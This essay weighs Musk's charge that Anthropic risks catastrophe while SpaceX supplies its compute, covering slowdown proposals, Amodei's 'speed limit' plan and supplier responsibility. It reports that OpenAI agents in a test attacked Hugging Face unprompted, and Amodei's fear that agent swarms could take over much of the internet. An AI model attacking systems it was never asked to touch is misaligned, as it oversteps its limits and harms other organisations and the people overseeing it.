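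AI has also started to speed up its own development. The Council on Foreign Relations reports that by the second quarter of 2026, the typical Anthropic engineer was producing eight times as much code a day as two years earlier, and AI models wrote 80% of the company's code. Research isn't necessarily eight times as fast as a result, but Anthropic is using its best models to help build better ones, a process that Amodei says could advance faster than people's ability to control AI.

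The claim that AI was coming anyway was weaker when Anthropic started than it is now. Amodei had helped lead OpenAI's work on GPT-2 and GPT-3, the models that preceded ChatGPT. The journalist Karen Hao argues in her book *Empire of AI* (2025) that other companies and investors held back from spending huge sums on bigger models until ChatGPT came out. If she is right, Anthropic's founders helped start the race they later called inevitable. But if Anthropic stopped now, many of its researchers and customers would probably move to the several other companies that build frontier models.

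Anthropic's proposal to let outside evaluators work inside the labs is the clearest sign that its caution spreads. Anthropic committed to this in September, and Altman promised that OpenAI would do something similar. Amodei says Anthropic has since begun working with such evaluators, and that a White House accord recommended similar steps for the whole industry. Anthropic's influence wasn't the only cause, because the industry had also had a bad scare that summer.

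Anthropic has sometimes given up sales as well. In the spring it declined to release its Mythos model to the public, saying the model was too good at finding software vulnerabilities. But caution doesn't rule out accidents, and Amodei acknowledges that Anthropic's systems have been involved in incidents similar to OpenAI's that summer, though less severe.

This evidence supports Anthropic's sincerity better than its claim to have reduced the overall risk. AI development has fairly clearly sped up, but there is less evidence that competitors have become safer, and much of it is Amodei's own account.

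### The proposals to slow down

In June, Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark and Marina Favaro, who leads the company's research institute, called for a system that would let AI developers and governments jointly slow or pause frontier work, Quartz (2026) reported. They warned that without a coordinated slowdown, many actors would keep developing AI at "breakneck speed", according to SiliconANGLE (2026).

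Some researchers were suspicious. Scientific American's *Anthropic warns AI could soon start improving itself. Critics aren’t convinced* noted that the call came days after Anthropic had confidentially filed to sell shares. Mark Riedl, a computing professor at Georgia Tech, accused the big AI companies of joining a "hype train" about self-improvement. Rules that slow every company equally can also help the one already ahead, which by July was Anthropic.

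Amodei gave two reasons for the slowdown he called for in September. The first was that AI was improving much faster, mainly because it was helping to build the next generation of AI. The second was that during a test that summer, a swarm of OpenAI's agents (AI programs that carry out tasks on their own) had attacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, although nobody had asked them to. He feared that within six to twelve months a more capable swarm could take over much of the internet.

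In 2023, Musk signed the open letter calling for a pause, three years before Amodei wanted to slow down. Amodei wrote that he hadn't supported a slowdown then because the models were too weak for researchers to learn much from them about the dangers, and that studying them would have been like studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria.

On a podcast on 14 September, Musk went further than "Dario is right". *Is AI safety a smokescreen?* (Legum, 2026) quotes him calling the danger "very significant at this point" and saying that when many people at Anthropic and OpenAI call their own models very dangerous, "I think we should believe them". Legum called the solutions in Amodei's plan relatively toothless and saw no substantive sign that Anthropic was reining in its own development.

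On 30 November, nearly three weeks after news of Musk's mockery, Amodei published a second essay proposing laws for frontier AI. Stanton (2026), in *Anthropic CEO names 5 principles for AI rules as Democrats eye oversight*, sets out what they would require:

- Companies would assess the risks each time they began training a frontier model or using one internally, and disclose serious incidents.
- Government agencies or licensed outsiders would test the models, and the government could block training, internal use or release.
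- Outside evaluators would have roughly the same access as employees.
- A "speed limit" would make companies wait before using a much more capable model to improve its successors.
- Legislation would limit how fast AI capabilities advance across the industry.

Amodei also announced steps Anthropic would take without waiting for a law. For 14 days after training a model that advances the frontier, it won't use that model for research aimed at making later models more capable. It has put off training its next model from November until at least January, to improve security and alignment (getting a model to behave as its developers intend). Parekh (2026), in *AI: Dario’s ‘Pacing 2.0’*, adds that Anthropic is moving more than 100 additional technical staff to safety and security, and has paused the general release of new frontier models until it gets better at detecting misuse.

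This partly answers Legum's complaint. Parekh notes that American labs are rarely more than a few months apart, so Anthropic could lose much of its lead by delaying six weeks or more. The 14-day wait is less impressive, because it is only about a sixth to a quarter of the 60 to 90 days that Amodei suggests the law should require of everyone. He said the wait could grow over time, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI* (2026).

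Anthropic's own delays can't make the world safe if no other company joins in. Amodei recognises this, writing that even if most frontier companies operate safely, the public could be at risk if a single company defects. That is a good argument for legislation, but it also limits how much safety Anthropic can claim to provide just by competing.

### Whether either company can build superintelligence

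Musk and Anthropic both assume that superintelligence is possible. Cal Newport, a computer scientist who writes about technology, doesn't think either is close to building it. In *Superintelligence is a Fairy Tale. But Chasing It Can Still Cause Harm*, Newport (2026) argues that nobody knows how to build such a machine or whether one is possible, and that making language models bigger won't be nearly enough. He says the idea that the models will work out the rest by improving themselves is a fantasy dating from the 1960s.

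If Newport is right, Musk's charge fails because Anthropic can't create what it fears. But Newport's view also reflects badly on Anthropic. He thinks people who believe humanity's fate depends on winning a race become careless about the damage they do along the way. He gives the attack on Hugging Face as an example and calls OpenAI's experiment reckless. He wants the companies to concentrate on useful products and ordinary research safety.

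Newport's warning about carelessness has held up better than his view of the technology. AI now does so much of the work of building AI that self-improvement is no longer just a story. In June, Amodei observed in *Policy on the AI Exponential* that within four years AI had gone from barely writing a coherent line of code to writing most of the code at major AI companies. Parekh reports that by late November Anthropic had found and fixed more than 18,000 security problems in its own systems, with its models doing much of the finding.

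Newport can still reply that engineers choose the goals and supervise the work. Writing code is only part of research, and today's models may lack abilities that nobody knows how to add. These are good reasons to doubt that superintelligence has arrived, but they don't justify his confidence that it is many key innovations away. Even if Newport were right, a weaker form of Musk's charge would hold, because systems that can break into other companies' computers without being told to can do great harm before they count as superintelligent.

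Musk went to the opposite extreme on 22 November, when he wrote on X that "unequivocal super intelligence has arrived", according to a news item that srmanuel (2026) reposted on an internet forum in *Welcome to the Singularity*. He may not have meant this strictly, since the same day he wrote "Welcome to the singularity" about a claimed safety improvement in Tesla's driving software. If superintelligence had arrived, the disaster he had mocked Anthropic for risking would already be possible.

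### Musk's reasons for building AI

Musk gave much the same reason for founding xAI in 2023 as Anthropic gives for its own work. He thought a pause was unrealistic and wanted to create an alternative to the leading labs, according to *Hey Grok, Is Elon Giving Up on A.I.?*. In *Elon Musk and his archrival Sam Altman are racing*, Hagy (2023) quotes him as saying that human-level AI seemed to be coming anyway, so he could be "a spectator or a participant", and a spectator couldn't do much to influence the outcome. He also didn't want one company to dominate AI, and thought the safest AI would be as curious and truth-seeking as possible.

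By August 2026 Musk was gloomier. *Elon Musk Just Said Something About AI That's Literally Incomprehensible* (Landymore, 2026) relays a report in The Information about his first meeting with Cursor's staff. He told them that AI would inevitably become too advanced for people to control, and that SpaceX therefore had to build it before other companies did.

Landymore called this nonsense, asking why it would matter who builds an uncontrollable machine first. It would matter a great deal if the first superintelligence kept the values its developers gave it, much as parents influence what sort of people their children become even though they can't control them once they're grown. This argument would fit what Musk said in 2023 about a truth-seeking AI, though he isn't reported to have made it to Cursor's staff.

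Even on that reading, Musk's case for building AI is harder to defend than Amodei's. Amodei says that careful developers can keep the risks very small, and he wants laws to give them time. Musk told his staff that people would lose control whatever they did, so the outcome would depend on the character of a machine that nobody could correct afterwards. By October, after reading the records of Grok's training, he was worried about how his own company was shaping that character.

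Musk's accusation against Anthropic therefore also applies to him. He fears superintelligence and is trying to build it, so he may cause the disaster he fears.

### Whether that makes him wrong

Musk's inconsistency doesn't make the charge false. A smoker who tells a friend that smoking causes cancer is still right. Whether Anthropic makes the world safer by being in the race doesn't depend on what Musk builds or sells. Coxon or Mowshowitz, who don't run AI companies, could make the same argument, and Anthropic would owe them the same answer.

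Musk may lose the standing to blame Anthropic. The philosopher G. A. Cohen argued in *Casting the First Stone* (2006) that one can silence a critic without defending what the critic condemns, by replying either that the critic does the same thing or that the critic helped to bring it about. Anthropic could make both replies to Musk, but neither would show that what it is doing is safe.

The inconsistency also makes it harder to tell how seriously Musk means the charge. If he thought Anthropic was likely to cause a catastrophe, he would have a strong reason not to rent it more chips. He may think the danger is real but small, or that refusing would make no difference, or he may have been joking.

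### What SpaceX is responsible for

A supplier doesn't usually share the blame for everything its customers do. In *United States v. Falcone* (1940), the US Supreme Court held that merchants who sold sugar and yeast to illegal distillers had not joined a conspiracy merely by supplying them. Three years later, in *Direct Sales Co. v. United States*, it upheld the conviction of a drug company that had sold a small-town doctor huge quantities of morphine. The Court distinguished the two cases by the kind of goods, the quantities and how long the company had kept up the sales.

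Building frontier AI is legal, so neither case applies to SpaceX directly, but the same considerations help in judging the sale morally. Chips are more like sugar than morphine, since customers use them for many kinds of harmless work. But SpaceX supplies them in enormous quantities under a continuing contract. Musk, its chief executive, has also said that people should believe the warnings about what Anthropic makes, so he can't plead ignorance. In May he claimed a right to take the chips back if Claude harmed humanity, which only makes sense if he thinks their use is partly his concern.

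One defence is that SpaceX's chips run Claude for customers and don't train it. Anthropic's compute chief, Tom Brown, said in May that the company would use Colossus for inference. If it still does, SpaceX is helping Anthropic sell its current model, not build a dangerous new one.

This defence is weaker than it looks, because revenue from inference pays for training. Judging by Anthropic's third-quarter accounts, the capacity described in its October filing would bring in $14 billion to $26 billion a year more than it costs to rent, which Anthropic could spend on salaries, training and other expenses. Running Claude on that capacity also frees other chips for training.

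The line between inference and training also matters less once AI helps to build AI. Claude is doing inference when it writes code for its successor, and Anthropic's 14-day wait applies to this kind of work. It isn't public whether Anthropic does any of it on SpaceX's machines. Brown's statement predates the October agreements.

SpaceX could also say that Anthropic would have bought the capacity elsewhere. Over several years that is mostly true, because most of Anthropic's planned capacity comes from other suppliers, and it would be building frontier models even without SpaceX. It is much less true in the short run, because hardly anyone else could have delivered so quickly. So SpaceX probably hasn't determined whether Anthropic builds more powerful AI, but it has helped Anthropic grow faster, and Amodei and Musk both said in September that speed was dangerous.

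Musk can't easily mock Anthropic and also defend SpaceX by saying that someone else would have sold Anthropic the chips, because Anthropic can likewise say that someone else would have built the AI. If the argument excuses SpaceX, it also partly excuses Anthropic. Anthropic at least adds that it does the work more carefully than its competitors would. Musk could make a similar claim only if SpaceX attached better conditions to its chips than another supplier would have.

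Selling Anthropic more capacity doesn't flatly contradict Musk's post that "Dario is right". Amodei wants to slow the improvement of AI models, and Anthropic can use more chips to serve more customers without making its models more capable. But a company that supplies this much computing power could do more for a slowdown than post about it. When the two companies enlarged their agreements in October, SpaceX could have asked Anthropic to keep the evaluators it had promised, or to wait before using new models on its own research. Anthropic would have found such terms hard to refuse, since it was publicly asking governments to impose them. The contracts are secret, so SpaceX may have asked, but in public Musk has talked about selling Anthropic another 10 gigawatts.
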